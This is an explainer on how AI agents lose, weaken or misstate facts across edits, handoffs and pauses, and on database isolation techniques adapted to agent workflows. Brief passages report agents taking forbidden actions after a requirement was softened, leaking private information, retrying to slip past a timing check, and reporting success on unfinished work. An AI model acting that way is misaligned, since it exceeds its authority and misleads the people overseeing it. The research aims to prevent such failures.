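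Agents also retype whole documents when they edit them. To measure how much this damages them without a person marking every result, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* used pairs of edits that should restore the original document. In one pair, a model splits an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. The researchers chained ten pairs, or 20 edits, and scored the result with a separate program for each of 52 kinds of document. The programs ignored harmless changes, such as 200 g becoming 0.2 kg.

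Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the best of the 19 models, lost about 25 per cent of a document's content on average. Roughly 80 per cent of the damage came from drops of at least ten points over a single pair of edits, and about half of Opus 4.6's runs contained at least one such drop. Checking only the first few edits would therefore often give false reassurance. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which a reader is less likely to notice.

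Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by about six points on average. The models still rewrote many files in full instead of changing them with code, and the tool output lengthened their prompts. The researchers used a basic runtime, so a better one might reverse this result. They also chose edits that reorganize a document, which are harder than changing one line. Most models handled Python code without loss. Over 16 months, the share of content that OpenAI's models preserved rose from 15 to 72 per cent.

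*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how repeated rewriting can distort facts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, translated a news item into Thai and back 100 times. The original reported that a court had fined a lorry driver whose load had destroyed a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 appeared in every round, but its currency and meaning changed. A check for the number alone would have passed the final version.

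### Handing the work to another agent

When one agent finishes its part of a task, it usually passes a written note to the next agent, which can't tell what the note leaves out. Suppose the purchasing agent writes "certificate valid in the register at 09:00; confirm before payment". A planning agent turns this into "valve certified; confirmation advisable", and the agent that pays treats the confirmation as optional.

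*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of weakening in 1,296 simulated office tasks. In each, a reviewing model correctly identified something that had to happen before an action, such as a security approval before the agent could send a file. The researchers varied only the note that reached the acting agent. When the runtime passed on the requirement as a fixed set of fields, the requirement survived every time and no agent took a forbidden action. A series of summaries weakened or lost it in 97 per cent of cases, and the agent then took the forbidden action in 32 per cent. When the note instead left the problem for somebody else to resolve later, agents took forbidden actions in 61 per cent of cases, although fewer of these notes had lost the requirement.

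The researchers then repaired damaged notes by adding four items: a label with an instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85 per cent to zero. Telling the agent to check its authorization cut the rate to 1.6 per cent, but it left the notes damaged, so a later agent without that instruction could still take forbidden actions. The tasks were synthetic, and the model wrote each simulated series of summaries in a single response, so real chains of agents may lose requirements at a different rate.

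Claims, unlike requirements, tend to become firmer. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rephrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the stated certainty as to lower it. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it in 20 per cent of the medical sentences after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. GPT-5.4-mini judged the changes, and its judgements were closer to the human average than those of individual people, although people often disagreed with one another. Softened requirements and firmer claims both make an agent more likely to go ahead.

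Changing agents does not cause most of the loss. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small games whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds with its full history. In another, a chain of eight agents played one round each, passing a 300-character note from one agent to the next. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds.

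Liu then changed one thing at a time. Giving each new agent the complete record removed the loss. When agents kept the 300-character limit but wrote each note from the complete record instead of the previous note, they recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where it was largest. Most of the harm therefore came from summarizing summaries. Telling the agents to record evidence or keep a ledger of confirmed and open points changed little. These agents were passing on rules they had to work out for themselves, which is harder than passing on a price they had read. In both cases, though, a runtime can save the original readings and write every new summary from them.

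### Running a step again after a pause

A workflow may stop because a manager needs hours to consider an order or because a server crashes. When it resumes, the runtime can reuse the saved result of an earlier step or run the step again. If the step includes a call to a language model, running it again may produce different text even if nothing else has changed.

Temporal, a widely used workflow engine, logs the result of each completed step and reads those results back after a crash, so a model call that had finished returns its recorded answer. If the crash came before a step reported its result, Temporal may run that step again from the start. LangGraph, a library for building agents, saves the agent's state between steps. But when a step pauses to ask a person something, LangGraph restarts that step from its first line once the person answers.

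If a developer puts drafting an order and requesting approval in the same step, the agent can send an order that the manager didn't approve. Suppose the manager approves a draft for one valve with delivery included. The step then restarts, and the model drafts the order again but omits delivery. The runtime sends the second draft using the approval for the first. Putting the drafting in its own step prevents this, because LangGraph saves the finished draft before pausing for approval.

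When a step fails halfway, some of its changes may already have taken effect. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined agents that write blocks of code to make several changes at once in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. When a block failed partway through, the agent wrote a new one and continued. Of 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 ended with lasting harm to the data, or about 25 per cent after correcting for how the sample was drawn. Looking for repeated calls would have found 75 per cent of the duplicated changes but only 41 per cent of all the harm.

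The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request and ignore it. Trofimov and Novikov let a model supply these keys and saw no detectable benefit, because the model made up a new key for the same operation. Their pilot had only 17 episodes, too few to rule out some benefit. The key also has to stay the same across the restart, so the runtime should create and store it.

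### A protected fact record

All four problems become less serious if the runtime stores important values outside the model's text. The agent's copy then stays fixed, but the source can still change. A protected fact record can work as follows.

1. When a tool returns a result, the runtime saves the original output and copies the value from it directly. On a web page, the model can point to the relevant passage, but it shouldn't type the value into the record, because a retyping error would then enter at the start.
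2. The runtime or a person checks the value against an authoritative source and notes who or what did so.
3. The runtime adds an entry with a short name. Nobody can edit it afterwards. A later reading becomes a new entry that points to the one it replaces.
4. When the model plans an action or writes to another agent, it uses the name, for example "pay total-1 to account-1".
5. Just before the commit point, the runtime looks up the names and inserts the values into the email or payment.
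6. The runtime then searches the finished text for amounts, dates, account numbers and other exact values. If it finds one that doesn't match an entry named in the plan, it holds the action.

The last step catches values that the model typed itself, but it can miss a correct number in the wrong place. Payment forms are easier to check than emails because each value has its own field, so the runtime can require the amount to come from total-1 and the recipient from account-1.

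For the valve, the record at 09:00 might look like this. The expiry times are the factory's own choices.

| Field | price-1 | account-1 | certificate-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 480.00 | Number ending 4417 | Valid |
| Unit or type | Euros, excluding tax | Supplier's bank account | Certificate status |
| Source | Product page | Accounts system | Certifier's register |
| Time read | 09:00 | 09:00 | 09:00 |
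| Version token | Hash of the page text | Revision 12 | Version 31 |
| Expiry | 12:00 | 17:00 | 10:00 |
| Verifier | Runtime; the page is authoritative | Runtime, against the signed contract | Runtime, by direct lookup |

The runtime also copies the version token, since a model can misstate that too. It calculates the price with 20 per cent tax, €576, and records it as total-1 with a link to price-1. At 09:50 the conversation summary still loses the words "excluding tax", but the runtime builds the approval request from the record, so the manager sees €480 excluding tax and €576 to pay. If the model types "€480" into the payment form, the last comparison detects that the amount doesn't match total-1 and holds the payment.

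At 11:05 the entry certificate-1 has expired, so the runtime has the agent check the register again. The register shows that the certifier suspended the certificate at 10:45. The agent's notes record this new reading as certificate-2, and the payment stops because of the suspension. Without it, the order would have gone ahead with the old price and the closed bank account, because neither of those entries had expired.

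Protecting a record also preserves any false or outdated value in it, but the record shows where the value came from and when, which makes a mistake easier to trace.

### Evidence for the parts of the record

Researchers have tested several parts of this design separately. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes one version of steps 4 and 5, built mainly to stop attackers from steering an agent through text in its tool results. The runtime keeps each tool result in memory and shows the model only a variable name, which the runtime later replaces with the stored value. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) compares copying a whole network of linked items into the prompt with giving the model a reference through which it can look up the parts it needs. Copying was generally less accurate when the model answered questions about the network. Large networks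 also stopped fitting into the prompt, so some of the difference reflects size rather than copying errors. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) builds the same idea into a runtime where the model works on live program objects instead of text descriptions of them.

Storing facts separately also protects them during summarization. Zahn and Chana kept each fact as a database entry with a subject, a property, a value and a source, and found that every answer remained correct after compaction. This is expected when software looks up an exact key, and it doesn't test whether the entry was right to begin with. Wang and colleagues used a separate model to extract users' instructions and attach them to each summary, and more than 90 per cent of the instructions survived. Asking the summarizer to look for instructions also helped, but it kept fewer than 40 per cent in ordinary chat conversations.

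*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the memory kept a claim but lost the source's limits on its use. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. The review also reports that once facts had reversed, memories that kept every old entry did worse than no memory at all, while withdrawing contradicted entries kept answers accurate. In the purchase, the runtime should therefore keep certificate-1 for later inspection but give the agent only certificate-2.

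Magentic-One, a system of cooperating agents that Microsoft researchers released in 2024, used an earlier form of the record. Its lead agent starts a task by listing given or verified facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. Separating guesses from verified facts helps with planning, but the list is ordinary text written by the model, so nothing protects its values from being changed. When progress stalls, the model rewrites the list and may move a guess into the verified group.

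### Deciding what to accept

A record can preserve a mistake, so the runtime needs a rule for which records to accept. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates writing a memory from accepting it as a belief. In the paper's example, a customer-service agent looks up order 841 and learns that the customer can have a refund. MemTX, the software layer between the agent and its memory, first stores this as a tentative record.

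When the agent asks to commit the record, MemTX runs four checks. The writer must be confident enough or the source trusted enough, the current time must fall within the record's period of validity, the record must not conflict with another one about the same thing, and nothing it depends on may be awaiting withdrawal. In a conflict, the agent's write fails if somebody committed a different value after the agent began its work, even if the agent's write comes from a more authoritative source. Otherwise the more authoritative source wins, and if different sources are equally authoritative, MemTX asks the user to decide.

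Until then, MemTX blocks actions that the agent can't undo, such as the refund. If a belief later turns out to be wrong, MemTX follows the recorded links from that belief to everything derived from it. It withdraws dependent beliefs and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It also logs the reversal of any action that the agent can undo and flags the rest. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes a related design for data analysis, in which only validated steps enter an append-only workspace and failed attempts stay out of the agent's memory.

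Li and colleagues tested MemTX against eight other memory systems on 90 scripted cases. Sixty contained a corrupted, late or conflicting memory, and 30 were ordinary tasks that an overcautious system would fail. Across five models, MemTX succeeded in 76 to 96 per cent of cases. It came first with four models and effectively tied with the best alternative on the fifth, GPT-5.5, which was the strongest. On 56 harder cases, it succeeded in 88 to 93 per cent with the four stronger models and 52 per cent with the weakest. In a separate set of 24 refund tasks, MemTX was the only system that never led to a wrong refund with any model.

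MemTX's lead may shrink on ordinary work, because the researchers wrote these cases around the failures it is meant to prevent and rebuilt most of the competing systems themselves. In the main tests, the check before an action blocked it only while a tentative record was pending. A stricter setting requires at least one fully approved record in memory, but it need not be the record the action uses. A payment could pass because the certificate was fully approved, even if the account number was not.

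In some of the harder cases, an agent also copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. None of the nine systems solved this problem, and every model failed all of these cases. MemTX can block such a copy if the agent declares where the text came from, but GPT-5.5 retyped the information without declaring its source, so MemTX had nothing to check. A retry could also defeat the timing rule. After MemTX rejected an outdated write, the agent tried again, and the second attempt no longer counted as late because it had begun after the newer value arrived.

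Li and colleagues conclude that a record of origin has to stay with the content until the agent acts on it. The last comparison in the protected fact record partly meets this need for exact values, since the runtime can match an account number however it reached the payment form. It can't match a reworded claim in the same way. If an email describes the valve as "fully certified", the text doesn't show whether those words came from the register or from the supplier's own page.

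## What does database isolation guarantee, and where does it fall short for agents?

A source can change after an agent reads it, even if the agent keeps a perfect record of the reading. Database engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because their systems let many programs read and change the same records at once. Their methods work well when every fact is in one database and the task takes milliseconds. The valve purchase meets neither condition, because it depends on a supplier's web page and takes two hours.

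### What a transaction promises

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. When the transaction commits, all its changes become permanent. If something fails before then, the database discards them all. So if a transaction records a purchase and reduces a budget, the database can't keep only one of those changes.

Isolation is a database's guarantee about transactions that run at the same time. The strictest standard, serializability, guarantees the same result as running the transactions one after another in some order. Weaker levels usually run faster but allow specific errors, called anomalies.

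One anomaly is the non-repeatable read. An agent reads the valve's price as €480 and confirms that it is within a €500 limit. Another program then raises the price to €510. The agent reads the price again to fill in the order and gets €510, so the order exceeds the limit.

In a lost update, one change overwrites another. Suppose two agents read a stock record that shows ten valves. One takes two valves and writes 8, then the other takes three and writes 7. The record now shows seven valves, but only five are left. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using one of the project's own tests.

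Write skew is harder to spot because the transactions don't overwrite each other's changes. Suppose a department has a budget of €1,000 and has spent €500. Two agents each try to make a €300 purchase. Each adds up the existing spending rows, calculates that its purchase would bring the total to €800, and records the purchase in a new row. Both totals are correct for the data the agents read, but the two purchases together bring spending to €1,100. If the agents had worked one after the other, the second would have found €800 already spent and stopped.

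### Six ways to protect a reading

Engineers have several ways to prevent these errors. They differ in what they keep from changing and in who bears the cost.

| Method | What stays still | For how long | Who waits or retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking | The source | Until the transaction commits | Others who need the same records wait |
| Snapshot isolation | The transaction's view of the source | Until the transaction ends | Readers don't wait; if two transactions change the same row, one retries |
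| Optimistic control | The source, during a brief check and write | The moment of commit | A transaction that fails the check starts again |
| Compare-and-set | One item | The instant of the write | A writer with an old version rereads and retries |
| Lease | The source | Until the holder releases it or it expires | Others wait, at most until it expires |
| Saga | Nothing between steps | Not applicable | Nobody waits; after a failure, the workflow reverses its earlier steps |

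**Locking.** *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, two-phase locking. A transaction takes a shared lock before reading a record and an exclusive lock before writing one, and keeps its locks until it commits. Several transactions can hold a shared lock on the same record, but none can write to it while another holds a lock. In the budget example, both agents take a shared lock on the department's spending, and each then waits for the other to release its lock before adding a row. The database breaks this deadlock by cancelling one transaction. That agent starts again, finds €800 spent and stops. The lock must cover the whole list of spending, because locks on the existing rows wouldn't prevent anyone from adding a new one.

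A lock also has to last from the read to the write. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) had four simulated agents compete to change the same orders. When each lock lasted for only one tool call, the agents made 4.9 conflicting changes per run, about as many as with no locks. Locking the whole workflow prevented the conflicts, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average.

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson et al., 1995) describes **snapshot isolation**, in which the database keeps older versions of its rows and a transaction reads every row as it stood when the transaction began. If two transactions change the same row, only the first to commit succeeds. This prevents non-repeatable reads and lost updates, but not the budget error, because the agents added different rows. A later extension, serializable snapshot isolation, also checks for conflicts between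 one transaction's reads and another's writes.

A snapshot gives a consistent view of a past moment, which may be out of date. Suppose all three facts about the valve were in one database, and the agent opened a transaction at 09:00. At 11:05 that transaction would still return the old price, the closed account and the valid certificate. Rereading the facts wouldn't help, because the values would come from the same snapshot, and the agent could mistake them for confirmation. To get current values, it has to end the transaction and start a new one.

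H. T. Kung and John Robinson set out **optimistic concurrency control** in 1981. A transaction runs without locks, keeps a list of what it reads, and saves its changes in a private buffer. At commit, the database checks whether another transaction has since changed anything on the list. If not, it applies the buffered changes. Otherwise it discards them, and the transaction starts again. In the budget example, the list includes the department's spending, so the agent that commits later fails the check.

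**Compare-and-set** is a conditional write to a single item, such as "change this record if it is still at version 12". On the web, a server can send a version token called an ETag with a record. The client returns the token in an If-Match header when it submits a change, and the server refuses the change if the token no longer matches. Zheng and colleagues note that the DynamoDB database and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, have equivalents. For the budget, compare-and-set works if the running total has its own row, because both agents then try to change that row from 500 to 800 and only one succeeds. It doesn't work if each purchase is a new row, because neither agent has an old version to compare.

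In their ShiftGuard study, Zheng and colleagues also tested several of these methods on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They timed another program's change to fall between the check and the write. Checking first and then writing unconditionally led to unsafe writes in 45.5 per cent of trials, the same rate as not checking at all. Using a serializable transaction, or including a version check in the write itself, led to no unsafe writes under the conditions the researchers had specified. The median time was 0.10 milliseconds for the version check and 0.68 for the serializable transaction, so neither adds a noticeable delay to an agent's work.

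The version token has to come from the runtime. Zheng and colleagues found no unsafe writes when they used the version number the runtime had recorded. When they used the number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a wrong number sometimes happened to match the record's new version.

A lease is a lock with an expiry time, so an agent that crashes can't block everyone else indefinitely. A supplier's promise to hold a price until noon works similarly. However, an agent may pause, lose its lease and then act as if it still had it. To prevent this, each new lease comes with a higher number, called a fencing token, and the target system rejects any request with a number lower than the highest it has accepted. Choosing the expiry time is also a tradeoff, since a short lease may run out before the manager answers and a long one keeps others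 waiting.

**Sagas.** Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for tasks too long to run as a single transaction. A saga divides the task into short transactions and pairs each one with an action that reverses it. If a travel agent can't book a hotel, for example, it cancels the flight it has already booked. Before the cancellation, other people can see the flight booking and act on it. A saga can undo the completed steps of a failed task, but it doesn't keep facts from changing while the task is under way.

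### Agents take too long

*ATCC* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an agent that searched for flights and booked seats. Its transactions lasted about 20 seconds on average, nearly 70,000 times as long as ordinary ones, which took about 0.3 milliseconds. None of that time was spent waiting for human approval, and a two-hour wait for a manager would be 360 times as long as the agent's average transaction.

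Locking makes other users wait while the agent thinks, while optimistic control wastes the agent's earlier thinking if there is a conflict. In the flight test, a single cancelled transaction could waste about 100,000 tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Agents also read widely before settling on a plan, so other people's changes are more likely to affect something they have read.

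Lyu, Zhang and colleagues tested locking and optimistic control on ten tasks in which two agents were bound to interfere with each other. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 4 per cent faster than running the agents one after the other. Optimistic control cancelled an agent's work 0.95 times per trial, was slower than running them one after the other, and used 83 per cent more tokens.

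Khan found much lower costs than Lyu, Zhang and colleagues did. Snapshot isolation used about 8 per cent more tokens on one of three workloads, with no clear increase on the others. Locking raised the cost of the worst-affected workload by 62 per cent with OpenAI's gpt-4o and 124 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The studies probably differ because of how often their agents conflicted, since Lyu, Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that would cause conflicts. In Khan's further test, token use rose in line with the share of cancelled attempts, at roughly one repeated model response per cancellation. If a company's agents rarely use the same records, ordinary database methods may be cheap enough.

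### No single transaction covers every fact

Three organizations hold the facts about the valve, and no shared transaction can lock their systems or take a snapshot of them all. So if the agent reads the price at 09:00 and the certificate at 09:02, the two values may never have been true at the same time.

Conditional writes have the same limitation. Lyu, Ren and colleagues, who designed ATR, a system for deciding which changes matter to a planned action, point out that a target system checking its own version token won't detect a change to a policy stored elsewhere. In their example of an £80 refund, if the company cuts the refund limit to £50, the order record keeps its old version number, so the conditional write still succeeds. To prevent this, the target system has to check the policy's version in the same transaction, or the agent needs an equivalent protection, such as a reservation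 or lease that the target enforces.

### Some actions can't be undone

A database can discard an uncommitted row, but it can't reliably recall an email that an agent has already sent. Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 cases in which an agent's email should not have been sent because the task failed, timed out, relied on a stale reading, belonged to a discarded plan or failed a final check.

A saga let 400 of the 500 invalid emails through because it could respond only after they had been sent. Restoring the workflow from a saved checkpoint and retrying let 200 through. Atomix let none through because it held each email until the whole task was ready to commit, and it still delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two other designs that held emails back did equally well, so the delay itself appears to provide the protection. The protection also depends on correct labels, since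 300 of the 500 invalid emails got through when the researchers misclassified the email action.

### The handoff that snapshot isolation missed

Khan tested teams of gpt-4o agents on three kinds of work. An editor and a reviewer worked on the same document, a planner wrote a plan for an executor, and a reporter, a triager and an engineer handled a ticket. Each team ran 100 sessions with no protection, 100 with locking and 100 with snapshot isolation, for a total of 900. Khan counted a session as faulty if an agent read a value, another agent changed it, and the first agent then finished its step using the old value.

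| Work | Faulty sessions with no protection | With locking | With snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing and reviewing | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Planning and executing | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Handling a ticket | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

These figures don't show how common the error is in real use. Khan had the editor and reviewer both read the document before either changed it, which guaranteed a conflict. The planner and executor worked in sequence, which almost ruled one out. In the editing task, both protection methods prevented stale reviews, but they did so by rejecting the reviewer's change in every session, so no review reached the document.

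In the three ticket sessions that snapshot isolation missed, the triager read the ticket, the reporter wrote a new version, and the triager then passed the next agent a decision based on the old one. Textbook snapshot isolation checks for conflicts only between writes. Khan's version also checked what an agent had read, but only if the agent wrote to the shared store. The triager wrote nothing there, so the runtime didn't check what it had read.

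A transaction that only reads can't damage the database, but an agent can still pass on facts that are no longer correct by sending them in a message or entering them in a form on another website. A runtime should therefore treat passing on information as a write and first check the reads it relies on. Khan describes a stricter setting that also checks agents that write nothing, and gives a machine-checked proof that it prevents this error within a formal model of a shared store.

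A stale reading doesn't always lead to a different decision. Khan measured how often a flagged mismatch would have changed an agent's decision and found rates from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the agent's role. An agent assessing the changed value was affected far more than one producing independent work.

Researchers disagree about how many of the failures in agent teams come from such conflicts. *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many apparent communication failures are stale reads and lost updates. Khan thinks the known failures are mostly a different problem, because current tests seldom make agents compete for shared records. *Position* matches types of failure to types of database anomaly, which gives a reason to look for these errors in failure logs. But it doesn't measure how often each type occurs, and it mainly covers systems in which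 agents explicitly share data.

### How agent transaction systems differ

Six designs from 2026 adapt database methods to agents. They differ in how they handle the long gap between reading and acting.

**ATCC adds locks as a task progresses.** Zhou and colleagues observed that their flight agent began with broad searches of data that rarely changed, then narrowed its options, and made most of its changes at the end. ATCC therefore starts every transaction without locks. A learned policy estimates how far the agent has got, how likely a conflict is and how much work a restart would waste, and adds locks accordingly. It can also give priority to a transaction that has already used a lot of reasoning. The researchers report up to 10,000 times the throughput of existing methods on agent-like workloads. But ATCC works only within one database, so it can't protect the supplier's price or the certifier's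 register.

Atomix delays a task's final commit until no earlier unfinished task can still affect the same resources. It first records what the task has read and what it intends to do, then closes the list to additions. Before the commit, Atomix lets reversible actions such as hotel bookings go ahead with a cancellation ready, but holds emails and bank transfers until then. If an earlier task changes something that a waiting task has read, Atomix cancels the waiting task so it can retry.

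Atomix can't make several irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If an email goes out and the payment then keeps failing, Atomix can only report what happened. It also tracks only activity that passes through it. If a supplier edited its own website, that wouldn't trigger a cancellation unless the developer had added a final check that rereads the page.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's file changes in a separate copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox until the runtime has examined the whole task. In the paper's example, an agent reads a log containing a password-like key, summarizes the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could leak the key.

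Without protection, all 45 test workflows led to a harmful action. Cordon stopped all 45, while versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time. The researchers designed the workflows around risks that appear only across several steps, which favours Cordon. Its rules cover secrets, permissions, rollback and approvals, but none requires a fact to be current. Cordon can restore the files and other local state it manages, but it cannot reverse changes in the outside world.

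**CoAgent tells the agent what changed.** In one of its tests, a repair agent had to fix several services running a faulty version of a program, while a second agent had to create a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty version before the repair and copied it. The repair agent had listed the affected services before the copy existed, so its repair missed the copy. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still ran the faulty program. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this.

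CoAgent gives the agents a fixed order at the start but lets them work at the same time. When an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has read, the runtime sends the later agent the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected part of its work. In the example, it updated only the program version in the trial copy. Developers give each reversible tool an undo action, which the runtime uses if changes arrive in the wrong order. Actions such as payments wait until every earlier agent has finished.

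This run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds for the agents working in turn, 53.1 with locking and 63.7 with optimistic control. Across the ten conflict tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as working in turn and used about 15 per cent more tokens. In 5 of 100 trials, the agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. The researchers used an inexpensive model and expect stronger ones to do better. Even so, a payment should not depend on this judgement alone. CoAgent can also announce only the changes it detects, so, like Atomix, it has difficulty with edits made elsewhere.

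**Agentic Transaction retries unsupported steps.** Sun and colleagues' data-analysis agent keeps only validated steps, which it checks in several ways. One check compares the model's confidence in its code with and without the evidence in the prompt. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may not be based on it, and the agent tries again. Parallel agents work in separate workspaces or on branches that they later merge. In preliminary tests, the system scored 10.6 per cent better than leading agents. Its checks are mainly meant to catch poor analysis, and a well-supported result can still depend on data that has since changed.

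**SemIso keeps the agent's own tools and instructions consistent.** *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) applies isolation to prompts, models, search indexes, company policies and tools, any of which developers can replace while a workflow is paused. In the paper's example, an agent gathers evidence about a supplier under one policy and waits for approval. When it resumes, the policy is stricter, the search index is new, and a tool's risk score means something different. Every call still succeeds, but the final report mixes incompatible assumptions.

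Mozafari identifies four errors of this kind:

- In semantic read skew, the same name refers to different versions at different times, such as the old policy before a pause and the new one afterwards.
- In compatibility skew, the parts don't work together properly. For example, the agent uses a new model to search an index built for an old one, and gets the wrong documents without an error message.
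- In context escape, a resumed step or a helper agent loses the versions it should have inherited.
- In merge skew, two branches each follow a consistent set of rules, but the workflow combines their results even though the rules conflict.

SemIso, Mozafari's prototype, can keep the same versions throughout, check that parts are compatible, and pass these requirements to resumed steps and helper agents. The weakest of the four isolation levels uses whatever versions are current and allows all four errors. Repeatable Semantic Read keeps versions fixed without checking compatibility, Compatible Read checks compatibility but allows updates, and Semantic Snapshot Isolation both fixes versions and checks compatibility. Mozafari suggests Compatible Read for a research assistant that needs recent information, and Semantic Snapshot Isolation for a compliance report that needs one consistent basis.

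Like a database snapshot, the strictest level can leave an agent working from outdated information. If the factory bans a supplier at 10:00, a purchase that still uses the 09:00 policy will be consistent but wrong. Agents therefore usually need to check the current version of safety and permission rules, even when the rest of the workflow stays fixed.

Mozafari checked the 100 most popular eligible public projects built with LangGraph for this risk. Of the 54 that could save and resume their work, four used tools or other resources that could change during a workflow and had no visible way to pin the version. With so few cases, the true share in similar projects could be from about 2 to 18 per cent. The audit shows that the error was possible, but not whether it happened. SemIso's checks took less than a tenth of a millisecond in most tests, excluding the overhead of storing old versions.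 Mozafari leaves shared writes and visible actions, such as payments, to future work.

### Combining the methods in one purchase

The factory can still use database isolation for the part of the purchase that it controls. It needs to keep the transaction short and leave the slow work outside it:

1. While the agent researches the valve and the manager considers the order, the runtime holds the order and payment back. It keeps no transaction open and no records locked.
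2. At 11:05, the runtime rereads the price, account and certificate. It stops if any of them no longer justifies the purchase.
3. The runtime opens a short transaction in the factory's database. It adds €576 to the department's running total if the budget still allows it, and places a payment instruction in an outbox. The database commits both changes or neither.
4. A separate program reads the outbox and sends the payment with an idempotency key, so that a retry doesn't pay twice. If the bank rejects the payment, the program returns the €576 to the budget.

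The short transaction prevents the budget error described at the start of this section, and no other department has to wait two hours for a lock. The outbox ensures that a crash can't leave the money reserved but the payment instruction lost. But as *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) notes, outboxes and protection against duplicates don't guarantee that every outside system acts exactly once. The paper, which proposes a broader standard called cognitive serializability, also requires a successful check to stay protected until the agent uses it. The factory has reduced the gap between reading and payment from two hours to perhaps a few seconds, but to close that gap for the price, it would still need a binding quotation or a conditional order.

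## Which changes should stop an action that is already planned?

A database can refuse a write because a record has changed, but the refusal doesn't show whether the change matters to the planned action. An agent that stops for every change discards good work whenever somebody corrects a spelling mistake, while an agent that ignores every change may buy a valve that the factory can't install. The runtime therefore needs to separate harmful changes from benign ones before the commit point.

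In a refund example from Lyu, Ren and colleagues, an agent finds that a customer received defective goods and hasn't had a refund. It proposes to refund £80, within its £100 limit, and waits for approval. The researchers consider five changes that could happen during the wait. Each gives some record a new version number, so a check that compares only version numbers treats them all alike. ATR, their system for deciding which changes matter, responds to them in four different ways.

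| Change during the wait | What it means for the refund | ATR's response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Only the presentation is out of date | Refresh: update the name and go ahead |
| The limit falls from £100 to £90 | £80 is still within the limit | Keep: go ahead as planned |
| A correction shows that the goods weren't defective | The reason for the refund has gone | Replan: drop this refund and reconsider the task |
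| The limit falls from £100 to £50 | The agent may no longer pay £80 | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Paying again would duplicate it | Block |

Replanning and blocking both stop the refund. ATR blocks the action when a condition concerning safety, authority, policy or an irreversible effect fails or can't be verified. It requests a new plan when the proposed action is no longer justified but the agent may still be able to complete the task another way.

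### How ATR finds the affected conditions

ATR stores each premise as a small test that software can run again. The refund has five: the order was delivered, the goods are defective, nobody has issued a refund, £80 doesn't exceed the limit, and the agent has authority to pay refunds. The model's written explanation may help an auditor, but ATR doesn't rely on it, because software can't recheck free text. The process works as follows:

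1. When the agent reads a record, ATR stores the value, its source and its version token.
2. When the agent makes a decision, ATR links the decision to the readings behind it and attaches the premises.
3. ATR links the decision to the action that the agent plans to take.
4. When a source changes, ATR follows the links from the old reading to any waiting action and retests the premises along the way.
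5. Just before the action, ATR reads the required sources again, in case it missed a change. It then sends a conditional write with the version tokens of the values it has just tested.

In tests that paused and resumed a workflow, ATR ran an average of 0.6 premise tests per change, compared with 6 for a system that retested everything. With 4,093 stored readings, it took about 9 microseconds instead of 2.6 milliseconds. Both times are negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond, so the larger benefit is that the agent can keep its work after a benign change.

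ATR chose the correct response in all 210,000 runs of the main experiment. These runs repeated just 15 cases: a refund, a cloud repair and a purchase, each with five possible changes. The researchers defined the correct answers with the same explicit rules that ATR follows, so the result shows that ATR applies those rules as written, but not that developers can write adequate rules for real work. The comparison with a plain version check is still useful because that check released no invalid action but made the agent replan in all 84,000 runs where the change was harmless.

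Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when ATR's links are incomplete. For each unsafe action in the test, only one link connected the changed reading to the premise that should have stopped the action. When they deleted 1, 5 and 10 per cent of those links at random, ATR allowed 0.95, 5.05 and 9.97 per cent of the unsafe actions. The percentages nearly match because nothing else in the test could stop an action whose link was missing. A developer who isn't sure which readings matter can link a decision to everything the agent read and accept more retesting, but this doesn't help if nobody wrote the premise.

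### Comparing versions or testing conditions

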